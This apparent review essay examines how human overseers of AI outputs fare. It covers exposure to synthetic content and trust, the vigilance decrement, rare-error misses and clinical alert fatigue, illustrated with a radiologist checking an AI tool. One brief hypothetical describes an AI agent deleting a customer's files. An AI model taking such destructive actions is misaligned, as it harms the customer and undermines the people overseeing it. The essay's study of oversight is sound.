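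She may also overstate how far people need to change. A skeptical default would make sense if false information had become much more common, but Dolezal and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of AI text and the rate of factual errors across 33 monthly samples of new websites. Most of the US adults they surveyed believed they were running into more false information as AI content spread, and people who rarely used AI were more likely than regular users to believe in its bad effects. Thirty-three months is a small sample for detecting a trend, and the analysis covered only English text, so pictures and video may well be worse. But on this evidence, trusting ordinary web text by default is about as reliable as it used to be.

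### Does judging more make people worse at it?

*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether constant exposure worsens people's judgment. The researchers showed 504 participants short news items, some written by people and others by one of seven language models. Participants used one slider to say whether a person or a machine had written the item and another to say whether it was real or fake, giving 2,438 judgments in total.

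In a study by Loth and colleagues, participants' accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% on their first ten items to 60.9% on items 21 to 30. Their accuracy at detecting AI authorship stayed at about 56% throughout. The researchers call this "asymmetric cognitive fatigue" and suggest that judging content takes more effort than judging origin. If so, someone could make readers worse at spotting fake news just by giving them more to read.

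But few participants got that far. The 504 people made 2,438 judgments, an average of fewer than five each. If everyone made at least one, at most 96 people can have reached item 21. Even that would require everyone else to have stopped after one item, so the real number was probably much smaller. The late figure therefore describes a minority who chose to keep going, unlike the early figure, which describes nearly everyone.

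Participants who kept going may differ from those who stopped early, so average accuracy could fall without anyone getting worse. Suppose those who kept going were right 61% of the time throughout and made a fifth of the judgments on the first ten items, while everyone else was right 74% of the time and stopped after those items. The average would fall from 71% to 61%. If the people who stayed were instead the keenest and most accurate, the figures would understate the real decline. Comparing the same people's early and late answers would show whether they got worse. Loth and colleagues leave that analysis to future work and call the trend exploratory.

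The contrast between the two kinds of accuracy is also doubtful. Guessing gives 50%, so a score of 56% has little room to fall. The published trend doesn't separate hits from false alarms, so it can't show whether people became more trusting over time or became worse at telling real from fake.

The median judgment took 34 seconds, so a typical participant would reach item 21 after about 11 minutes. A drop over 11 minutes of deliberate judging would be relevant to a content moderator, and perhaps to a radiologist with a long queue, but it would be weak evidence of how people are affected by months of half-noticed junk, most of which they never try to judge.

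Hurrying may be a simpler explanation for poor judgments than fatigue. Participants who took longer than the median were right about real and fake news 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster participants. Loth and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory too, and it may partly reflect which participants or items were slow. Still, it fits the lost-time route, in which people judge worse when they hurry, even if they aren't tired.

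### Better judgment or just more doubt

Another result from Loth and colleagues suggests that exposure to fakes might only make people more suspicious. Participants who said they knew more about fake news were somewhat more inclined to suspect a machine author (a correlation of 0.20), but hardly any more accurate. Exposure would be good practice for an overseer if it taught people to recognize fakes.

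Suppose a reader believes 80% of true stories and 40% of false ones, and a warning about AI fakes lowers those figures to 70% and 30%. A test that used only fakes would show an improvement, but her ability to tell true stories from false ones has barely changed. The rarer fakes are, the more this general distrust hurts her overall accuracy. If 90 out of every 100 stories she reads are true, she goes from judging 78 correctly to judging 70 correctly, because she wrongly rejects nine more true stories and catches only one more false one.

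*Echoes of Doubt* summarizes earlier experiments in which warnings about deception led people to reject true information along with the false. It also describes experiments in which some of the most common remedies for misinformation reduced false beliefs but also raised skepticism. Such remedies may still be worthwhile where falsehoods are common.

Labels on AI-made content have a similar side effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested one on a representative sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read the same article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page, but half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale. People who saw it were also less interested in learning more about the policy.

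That is a small drop, and the label had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation online. The label also lowered perceived accuracy less among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had expected. If knowing more about AI softens the reaction, the effect may shrink as people get used to the technology. However, one label in one survey is a mild treatment. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which labels that called a text misinformation, a stronger accusation, also lowered trust in unrelated information.

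Visible flaws can make people doubt a video even without a label. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed people an educational video about viruses, either in the original recording or in a version with visual distortions or a deepfaked presenter. Viewers of the altered versions found the lesson less credible but learned about as much from it. The experiments took place in 2023, and newer fakes have fewer visible flaws, so this cue should matter less now.

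Outside the laboratory, readers voice suspicion of AI less often than the general worry would suggest. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analyzed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. Only 4.4% alleged that AI had written the book, even though these reviewers were looking for something to complain about. The figure was 35% for books on generative AI, based on only 37 reviews, and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" to mean bland. The count misses readers who suspected AI and said nothing, but it gives no sign that people have come to distrust books in general.

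Dibia also describes earlier research in which people trusted text less if they believed AI had written it, but only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. An office inbox contains such a mixture. If the finding carries over to work, people will trust messages less when they suspect AI wrote them, and since people identify AI text at about chance, they will often suspect the wrong ones.

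### When doubt is useful to liars

General distrust also helps people with something to hide. Once people know that AI can fake a recording, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake, and some listeners will believe him. This is called the liar's dividend. Dolezal and colleagues mention it as a possible consequence of AI text, along with "reality apathy", in which people discount all online information because they can no longer tell what is real. They did not measure either effect.

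The dividend requires only that a false accusation of fakery sound plausible and be hard to disprove, so it can arise without any fake at all. Honest people whom others suspect face the same difficulty. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the matter was still unsettled when they wrote their account.

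The problem could also arise inside an oversight scheme. Suppose an employee sends her manager a screenshot of an AI agent deleting a customer's files. Anyone can now fake such a screenshot, so a manager who would rather keep the agent running has an excuse to ignore it. Provenance records might settle some of these disputes, but only if the manager is willing to check them.

### Less trust, more loyal readers

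A field experiment in Germany suggests that people who lose trust don't always disengage. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to show a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real ones. They then tracked what those readers did on the newspaper's site.

The readers' worry about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in the news fell by 0.1. They also trusted *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself less, but they used it more. Campante and colleagues report that daily visits rose by 2.5% immediately afterward, and that after five months 1.1% more of the subscribers had stayed. This cut the rate at which subscribers left by about a third, which implies that roughly two in a hundred left instead of three.

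Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which a reliable source becomes more valuable as fakes multiply. A reader may trust the newspaper a little less than before and still want it more, because her trust in everything else has fallen further. This response avoids both blind belief and cynicism. It also takes less effort than the constant doubt that worries Shen, because a reader who picks a good source does not have to investigate every picture.

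The experiment has limits. The participants already read a serious newspaper, and people who get their news from a feed may have no trusted source to return to. Participants also received only a single lesson about fakes, whereas the worry is about years of exposure. Campante and colleagues include a member of the newspaper's staff, although random assignment and records of actual behavior make the result more convincing than a survey would.

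### From the feed to the reading room

These experiments measured whether people believed an item, what they thought of the news, or what they read next. None exposed people to synthetic content and then gave them a separate oversight task with known errors, so there is no direct evidence that general distrust makes people better or worse at oversight.

The measured changes in attitude are small, so the effect could be slight even if distrust did carry over. As a rough illustration, suppose ambient content lowered the radiologist's criterion from c = 0 to c = −0.1, with d′ still at 2. Out of 1,000 AI readings, 50 of which are wrong, she would catch about one more error and wrongly flag about 24 more correct readings. Nobody knows how a shift in trust on a questionnaire translates into a shift in criterion, so the true numbers could be much larger, or zero.

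It is uncertain whether exposure to fakes lowers or raises people's trust in the AI tools they use at work. The usual view is that a radiologist who has seen too many fakes will start to doubt her AI tool as well. But she may see the tool as more like a trusted newspaper such as *Süddeutsche Zeitung* than like her social media feed, since the hospital chose it, a regulator may have cleared it, and it has usually been right. In that case, seeing a lot of junk elsewhere could make her rely on the tool more and miss more of its errors.

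## What declines when people watch for rare errors?

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for German submarines by radar missed more of them the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had strong reasons to pay attention. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. His experiments began the study of this decline, called the vigilance decrement. This research should help to show what the radiologist loses if long hours of checking an AI tool that is nearly always right make her worse at checking it.

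### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to report the jump. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 jumps in 20 minutes, or about 1% of the movements. Some people watched for an hour and others for two.

Participants missed more jumps after the first half hour and did not recover while they kept watching. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter about tank crews, puts the initial fall in accuracy at about 10%, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Participants who took a half-hour break after their first half hour recovered completely. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call or performance feedback also reduced or removed the decline, but urging participants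 to be especially attentive had no effect.

Shalev reports that the telephone message encouraged participants to try harder, so the encouragement may have helped as well as the interruption. Mackworth also told some participants to be on high alert, and to expect more signals, when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but those given this warning did no better than anyone else.

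Feedback still reduces the decline in newer experiments. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, the standardized drop in people's measured sensitivity during an 18-minute watching task was 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it. Feedback doesn't give people a rest, so tiredness is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the decline.

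### Ability, willingness or attention

People who report fewer jumps may have become less able to detect them (lower sensitivity), less willing to report them (a stricter criterion) or less attentive (more lapses). Psychologists have argued about which of these happens since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people adopt a stricter criterion as they watch, and J. Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they lose sensitivity. Hits did not fall over time in Broadbent and Gregory's experiments, however, so there was no decline for a stricter criterion to explain. Also in 1963, Jerison and Pickett suggested that observers sometimes stop attending to the display.

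Klein and Feltmate describe a review from the late 1970s in which Parasuraman found sensitivity losses only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. This suggested that both camps were right about different tasks. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that measured sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them, including many that did not fit Parasuraman's description.

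Thomson and colleagues replied that many such losses were artifacts of tasks with too few false alarms. They asked people to respond when a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, they included creatures without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets than household objects are, so people made enough false alarms to measure. They compared responses to the targets and these lures and found that participants had become stricter about when to respond but had not lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think Thomson's team ignored large parts of the literature. They also think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss in every vigilance task.

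### What a psychometric curve adds

Hit and false-alarm rates are only two numbers, which is too few to work out a person's criterion, her sensitivity, how often she lapses and what she answers when she does. Researchers can get around this by varying how obvious the signals are. A psychometric curve plots how often people report a signal against how strong the evidence for it is. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, use a model that, applied to errors in AI output, looks like this:

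P(report) = (1 − λ) × Φ((x − κ)/τ) + λ × π

Here x is the strength of the evidence that an item is wrong, κ is the cutoff above which the reviewer reports it, and τ is the amount of random noise in her judgment, so a larger τ means lower sensitivity. She lapses with probability λ, and during a lapse she reports an error with probability π whatever the item looks like.

A stricter cutoff moves the curve to the right, and lower sensitivity makes it flatter. Lapses lower its maximum, because someone who isn't looking misses even a glaring error. The table gives illustrative figures for how often a reviewer would report items of different kinds. She starts with κ = 2, τ = 1 and no lapses. In the cases where she does lapse, she never reports an error during the lapse.

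| Reviewer | No error (x = 0) | Faint (x = 1) | Borderline (x = 2) | Clear (x = 3) | Glaring (x = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| Stricter cutoff (κ = 2.5) | 1% | 7% | 31% | 69% | 99% |
| Lower sensitivity (τ = 1.5) | 9% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 98% |
| Lapses on 20% of items | 2% | 13% | 40% | 67% | 80% |

A manager who looked only at clear errors would see that all three reviewers had got worse, two of them by almost exactly the same amount. The manager could identify the reviewer who lapses from the results on glaring errors, and the one who has lost sensitivity from the results on items without errors.

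### The evidence on lost ability

McCarley and Yamani (2021) were the first to use these curves to study the decrement, in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*. They compared the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults and found all three changes. The participants became stricter, lapsed more and lost some sensitivity.

Later studies have cast doubt on the loss of sensitivity. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, found decisive evidence for a stricter criterion, more lapses and fewer reports during lapses, but no strong evidence for or against a loss of sensitivity. Another team fitted curves to existing data from 553 people who had done a different attention test. An earlier analysis of those data had suggested a loss of sensitivity, but Klein and Feltmate note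 that the curves pointed to lapses instead. The team that fitted the curves proposed that participants in the 2021 study had to remember a standard, and that their memory of it had become less exact while their perception stayed the same.

McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, then tried to provoke a loss of sensitivity. They showed 356 people pairs of small marks in moving visual noise, 40 times a minute, and asked them to report when the gap between the marks was too wide. Criterion, lapses and guesses all changed, but the researchers found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They also reanalyzed data from an earlier study and traced its apparent sensitivity loss to a badly specified model.

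McCarley and Yamani or their collaborators ran most of these studies, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. But Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, got a similar result with a different method. Their participants judged every image in a stream as short or long, which lets researchers distinguish a failure to respond from a decision that nothing was there. The criterion rose over time, and sensitivity did not change significantly.

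Measured sensitivity fell a good deal in the feedback experiment, which seems to contradict this. But the experiment used ordinary d′, which lapses can lower without any change in judgment, as they did for the radiologist who passed 18% of her readings without looking. People may still lose some real ability in fast tasks that strain memory, but for most watching tasks I expect changes in willingness and attention to matter more.

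### A task closer to checking AI output

Checking an AI system's work means thinking about what words and numbers mean, which is very different from watching a pointer. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley designed a cybersecurity task that is closer to this kind of checking. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers that supposedly measured activity on four servers. The numbers averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious activity, with a lot of overlap, and participants pressed a key when they thought the four numbers together looked malicious. A fifth of the displays were malicious. The analysis covered 180 people, who each did the task for 12 minutes.

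Between the first four minutes and the last four, participants' hits and false alarms each fell by only about one percentage point. The model's estimate of lapses rose from 5% to 7% of displays, but participants also became slightly better at estimating the averages, and the two changes partly cancelled out. Gyles and colleagues suggest that the criterion did not change because the instructions gave participants a number, 500, to keep in mind. If that is right, a reviewer with an explicit written standard may drift less than one who relies on a feeling for what looks wrong.

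This result is limited because the task lasted only twelve minutes and malicious displays were common. Gyles and colleagues cite another number task, with signals on at most 2% of trials, in which hits fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. They also excluded 20 people whose sensitivity was very low in any of the three blocks. They had planned this exclusion in advance to remove people who misunderstood the task, but it would also have removed anyone whose performance collapsed near the end.

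### Why people drift

People may adopt a stricter criterion simply because of what they learn from the task. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports the idea that people begin a watch expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they discover how rare they are.

Lapses need a different explanation. On underload accounts, watching gives the mind too little to do, so attention moves to something more interesting. In the cybersecurity task, the average lapse rate was about 6%, close to how often people in an earlier study said, when asked, that their minds were off the task. The match may be a coincidence, and people also lapse because of noises or moments of sleep. Boring work can still be hard. Participants rated the mental effort of the cybersecurity task at 80 out of 100, which fits the rival view that watching drains a limited mental resource. But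 on that view sensitivity should fall, and the newer studies mostly haven't found that it does.

*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) summarizes two studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the decline in performance during a task and the growth of mind wandering and media multitasking. This suggests that ambient content may harm oversight by being within reach when the work gets dull. The feed on the radiologist's phone may affect her work less through what she saw at breakfast than by offering a distraction from dull scans late in the afternoon. A hospital could address this by keeping phones out of the reading room.

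### People miss more when errors are rare

Apart from the effect of time on task, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. This is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes the experiment that made it well known. Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%.

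When threats are rare, people searching X-rayed baggage look at fewer objects and decide sooner that a bag is safe, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also need stronger evidence before they report a threat.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read had cancer. Later, six of them read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

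| | Cancer in about 1% of cases | Cancer in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. At least the seven that all six found were not too faint to see. The comparison is imperfect because the number of cancers wasn't the only difference between the laboratory and the clinic. A false alarm in the laboratory did not send a healthy woman for more tests, which may have made the radiologists more willing to report a suspected cancer.

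These figures don't exactly fit the usual explanation, a stricter criterion. By the standard formulas, the criterion c rises from −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic, but sensitivity, d′, also falls from 1.8 to 1.4. If only the criterion had changed, the radiologists would have flagged about 10% of healthy cases in the clinic instead of 20%. That is a difference of five cases out of 50, which could be due to chance or to stopping the search too early.

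*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people became less willing to call something a target when targets were rare, but only if they learned after each answer whether it was right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people began to count more things as targets. When errors are rare, a reviewer who gets feedback after every item mostly learns that there was nothing to find, so she stops expecting to find anything. Feedback that stresses her misses can have the reverse effect. Many people who check AI outputs rarely find out whether they were right, so the prevalence effect may be weaker for them, unless they already know that errors are rare, as mammographers know that cancer is.

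### When one output in a hundred is wrong

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers perform as the radiologists did. At the clinic's rates, they would miss 30 errors and raise 1,980 false alarms. At the laboratory's rates, they would miss 12 errors and raise 2,673 false alarms, which is about 39 more false alarms for each extra error caught.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the mistakes cost. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion as

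c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)] / d′

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. Take a reviewer with d′ = 2 who treats both mistakes as equally bad. With p at 1%, her best criterion is ln(99)/2, or about 2.3. She would then catch only about 10 of the 100 errors, with about five false alarms. If she kept her criterion at 0, she would catch 84 errors but raise about 1,570 false alarms, so she would make far more mistakes in total. A criterion of 0 is best only if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm.

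A reviewer who misses most of the rare errors may be doing what her employer asked, if it asked only for accuracy. In medicine or bank security, a miss may well be hundreds of times worse than a false alarm, so accuracy alone is the wrong goal.

### Reading isn't clock-watching

Mackworth's jumps were over in a moment, so anyone who looked away missed them, whereas an AI-written report stays on the screen. The radiologist can reread a sentence if she notices that her mind wandered, and she can slow down when a case is hard. The classic decrement is therefore probably a poor guide to her work. In 1971 Broadbent concluded from the research up to then that detections do not decline over a watch when the signals stay visible. Watching an AI agent's actions scroll past in real time is much more like Mackworth's task.

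The prevalence effect applies better to checking AI-generated content, since it appears in self-paced searches and among experts. But unlike a cancer on a mammogram, a false statement in a fluent summary may look just like the true statements around it. Even an alert reader may need to know the subject or check the source to find it.

These experiments are also weak evidence about the effects of ambient content, because researchers varied what people did during the task but rarely what they had done before it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several partial exceptions, in which people who had practiced with frequent signals later did better than people who had practiced with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the later test. Expectations can therefore outlast the session that created them. But people practiced and were tested on the same kind of task, and nobody knows whether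 expectations formed while reading email would carry over to reading head scans. If they did, an inbox full of obvious AI mistakes might make the radiologist more alert to errors.

If reviewers mostly keep their ability and lose willingness or attention, they should be able to recover much of what they lose, as Mackworth's participants did after a break. Willingness has proved harder to restore than attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues made to a search task to try to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

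## Why do people stop responding to warnings?

Hospitals and companies usually install alarms to help people find rare dangers, but people then ignore most of the alarms. This is usually called alert fatigue, which means responding less to warnings after receiving many that proved irrelevant or false. Despite the name, even a well-rested radiologist might ignore most alarms, because most alarms for rare dangers are false.

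### One real alarm in eleven

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 head scans show a dangerous bleed, and that software sounds an alarm for 95% of the dangerous scans and 10% of the 990 safe ones. On average it will sound 9.5 times for a bleed and 99 times for nothing. That makes about 109 alarms, fewer than 10 of them real. The share of alarms that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of cases that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm, and f is the share of safe cases that do.

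| Alarm | Alarms per 1,000 cases | Real alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 109 | 9.5 | 9% |
| Catches every dangerous case | 109 | 10 | 9% |
| Sounds for 1% of safe cases, not 10% | 19 | 9.5 | 49% |
| Only 0.1% of cases are dangerous | 101 | 0.95 | 1% |

Making this alarm more sensitive barely helps, while cutting its false alarms helps a great deal. The last row shows a problem for anyone who puts an alarm on an AI system's outputs. If the system improves and the alarm stays the same, people answer almost as many alarms as before but find a tenth as many errors.

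Ignoring an alarm that is mostly false can be sensible, depending on the stakes. If checking an alarm costs $10 and finds 80% of real problems, the check pays for itself under the break-even rule whenever a missed problem would cost more than about $143. Missing a reminder about a cheaper brand of drug may cost less than that, but missing a brain bleed would cost far more. The alarm is also still informative, since it raises the chance of a bleed from 1% to 9%.

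### Distrust, habituation and overload

People may ignore an alarm because they have learned that it is usually wrong. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, connect this to probability matching, in which people come to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right. Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike, because each one is then equally worth answering. A radiologist who answered a random 9% of the 109 alarms would find about one of the ten bleeds.

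Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus, and it can happen even if every warning is true. Overload happens when people can't sort useful warnings from useless ones because too many arrive at once or the work around them is too complicated.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. People who distrust an alarm should respond to it more if it becomes more accurate, while people who are habituated to it should respond more after a break or a change in its appearance. Overloaded people need fewer warnings at a time, however accurate each one is.

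In real accidents, the reasons people stop responding to warnings are hard to separate. Before a 2009 train collision in Washington, DC, the control system was sending dispatchers about 8,000 alerts a week about faulty track circuits, or one every 76 seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitized the dispatchers. But they had also learned that such alerts rarely meant a collision, and nobody could have investigated them all.

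People can distrust warnings without being tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one interviewee says of the hospital's ineffective alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A manager who asked this person about exhaustion would hear of no problem, even though the alerts were ineffective.

### Doctors override four alerts in five

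The best-studied warnings are those that appear when a clinician orders a drug. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of warnings about drugs that may interact and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision, since the doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the rate of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the studies must differ in their alerts, their standards or both. The trade publication HealthExec describes an older study in which Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts of many kinds. Providers overrode 53% of them, and the researchers judged about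 half of those overrides appropriate.

Many of the overridden alerts are correct. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all marked high severity, and found the content of 83% appropriate. The rest included 28 warnings about dangerous potassium levels from products that contain very little potassium. A doctor who overrides most alerts may therefore be dismissing some true ones that she already knew about or that make no difference to the patient.

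A high override rate is poor evidence of alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, and only three reported inappropriate overrides. Ray and colleagues argue that if clinicians had stopped engaging with alerts, they would override every kind at a similar rate. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

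By the first test, staff at one specialty hospital did distinguish between alerts. The hospital sorts its prescription alerts into three levels, and *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports the share at each level that led to an interception.

| Level | Alerts | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 97% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54% |
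| Reminder | 52,146 | 1% |

Although 67% of all alerts led to no interception, 97% of the most serious ones did lead to one. These alerts were mandatory, which may have left staff less choice, so the high rate should not be attributed entirely to attentiveness. But the hospital also used that level for fewer than 3% of its alerts.

People can keep responding to a narrowly targeted alert for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a warning that appears when a clinician orders certain painkillers for a patient whose genes slow their breakdown. Clinicians accepted 60% of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024, and never less in between. They accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had a record of taking such painkillers before. The published counts imply that they accepted 96% for other patients. This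 pattern looks much more like judgment than habituation, although some clinicians may have been too quick to assume that a drug was safe because the patient had already taken it.

### How many, and how often the same one?

Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City to try to separate overload from habituation. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received nearly 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and about 326,000 drug alerts. They accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

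Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. If that relationship holds across the whole range, adding reminders eventually reduces the total number that clinicians accept. A clinician who received six per visit would accept about 30% fewer in total than one who received three.

Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. About a quarter of the reminders had already gone to the same clinician about the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10% lower for every additional five percentage points in this share. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%.

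The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference, which counts against the theory that busy clinicians ignore alerts because they are worn out. But yearly totals partly reflect whether someone works full-time or part-time, and a part-time doctor can still have very busy days. The study was also observational. Clinicians who get more reminders have sicker patients, and although the researchers adjusted for this, those patients may have given them more good reasons to decline.

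Ancker and colleagues found little sign of habituation. They followed six new reminders from their introduction, and responses peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder. Patients who came in late in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are a small sample, though, and the researchers cite an earlier trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

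### Warnings that look the same every time

The evidence for habituation is stronger for computer security warnings. In *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while showing them security warnings, each several times a day. With repetition, activity in visual processing areas fell and people's eyes rested on fewer places on the warning. Both measures partly recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline. By the fifth day, people were looking at about a fifth fewer places than on the first.

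A brain scan can't show whether people act differently, so the same team ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. The students installed and ranked phone apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. They were told to reject any app that asked for one of four alarming permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and were tested on the list beforehand. About half the students always saw the permission warning in the same design, while the rest saw designs that kept changing.

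Both groups of students began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings changed in design rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so rejection rates can fall even when warnings are infrequent.

Distrust could explain some of the decline, because a student who installed a risky app learned that nothing bad happened. But this applied equally to both groups, and changing the warning's design still prevented 21 points of a 32-point decline, so its unchanging appearance probably accounts for about two thirds of the decline. The remaining 11 points could reflect distrust, boredom with the task, or habituation even to the changing designs.

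### What happens when hospitals cut alerts?

If most alerts are useless, hospitals can send fewer, and override rates fall when they do. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts.

That improvement could have happened without any pharmacist paying more attention. Suppose pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts, or 93%. If the hospital removes 500 alerts that they always overrode, they now override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. To test whether people have become more responsive, researchers need to compare responses to the remaining alerts before and after the others were removed, or measure what happens to patients.

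A randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units came closer to doing this. It limited drug interaction alerts to combinations that are high-risk for intensive care patients, and the units adopted the change at different times, in random order. Among 9,887 patients, doctors gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). This is good evidence that a short list of relevant alerts reduces high-risk combinations. It is weaker evidence that cutting alerts restores attention, because four of the nine units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so the trial added alerts there. The main result also counted the risky combinations patients received, not the injuries that followed.

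The benefit to patients is less certain. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies comparing care with and without interaction-checking software. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The odds of such an interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the studies could have missed a worthwhile benefit or a real harm. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government review, is more favorable about medication software in general. It finds moderately strong evidence that improved or targeted systems are associated with fewer medication errors and injuries from drugs. Both reviews could be right if interaction alerts are among the less useful features of this software.

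Wearable monitors for hospital patients have a similar problem with false alarms. Of the 48 studies of alerting covered by *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 reported mainly negative effects. Some staff, worn out by earlier experience, intentionally disabled alarms. If hospitals don't remove bad alarms, nurses may disable them along with the useful ones.

### Does ignoring one warning spread to others?

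Each group described so far had stopped responding to warnings they had seen before. The worry about ambient content is justified only if ignoring trivial messages also makes people ignore serious ones they have never seen.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019). They paid 600 people to sort web images of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each image, participants had to click "continue" on a small box showing their score. Some people saw one security warning after their first image, before any of these boxes, while others saw it after their fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14. The task appeared to load live websites, so the warning seemed to come from one of them.

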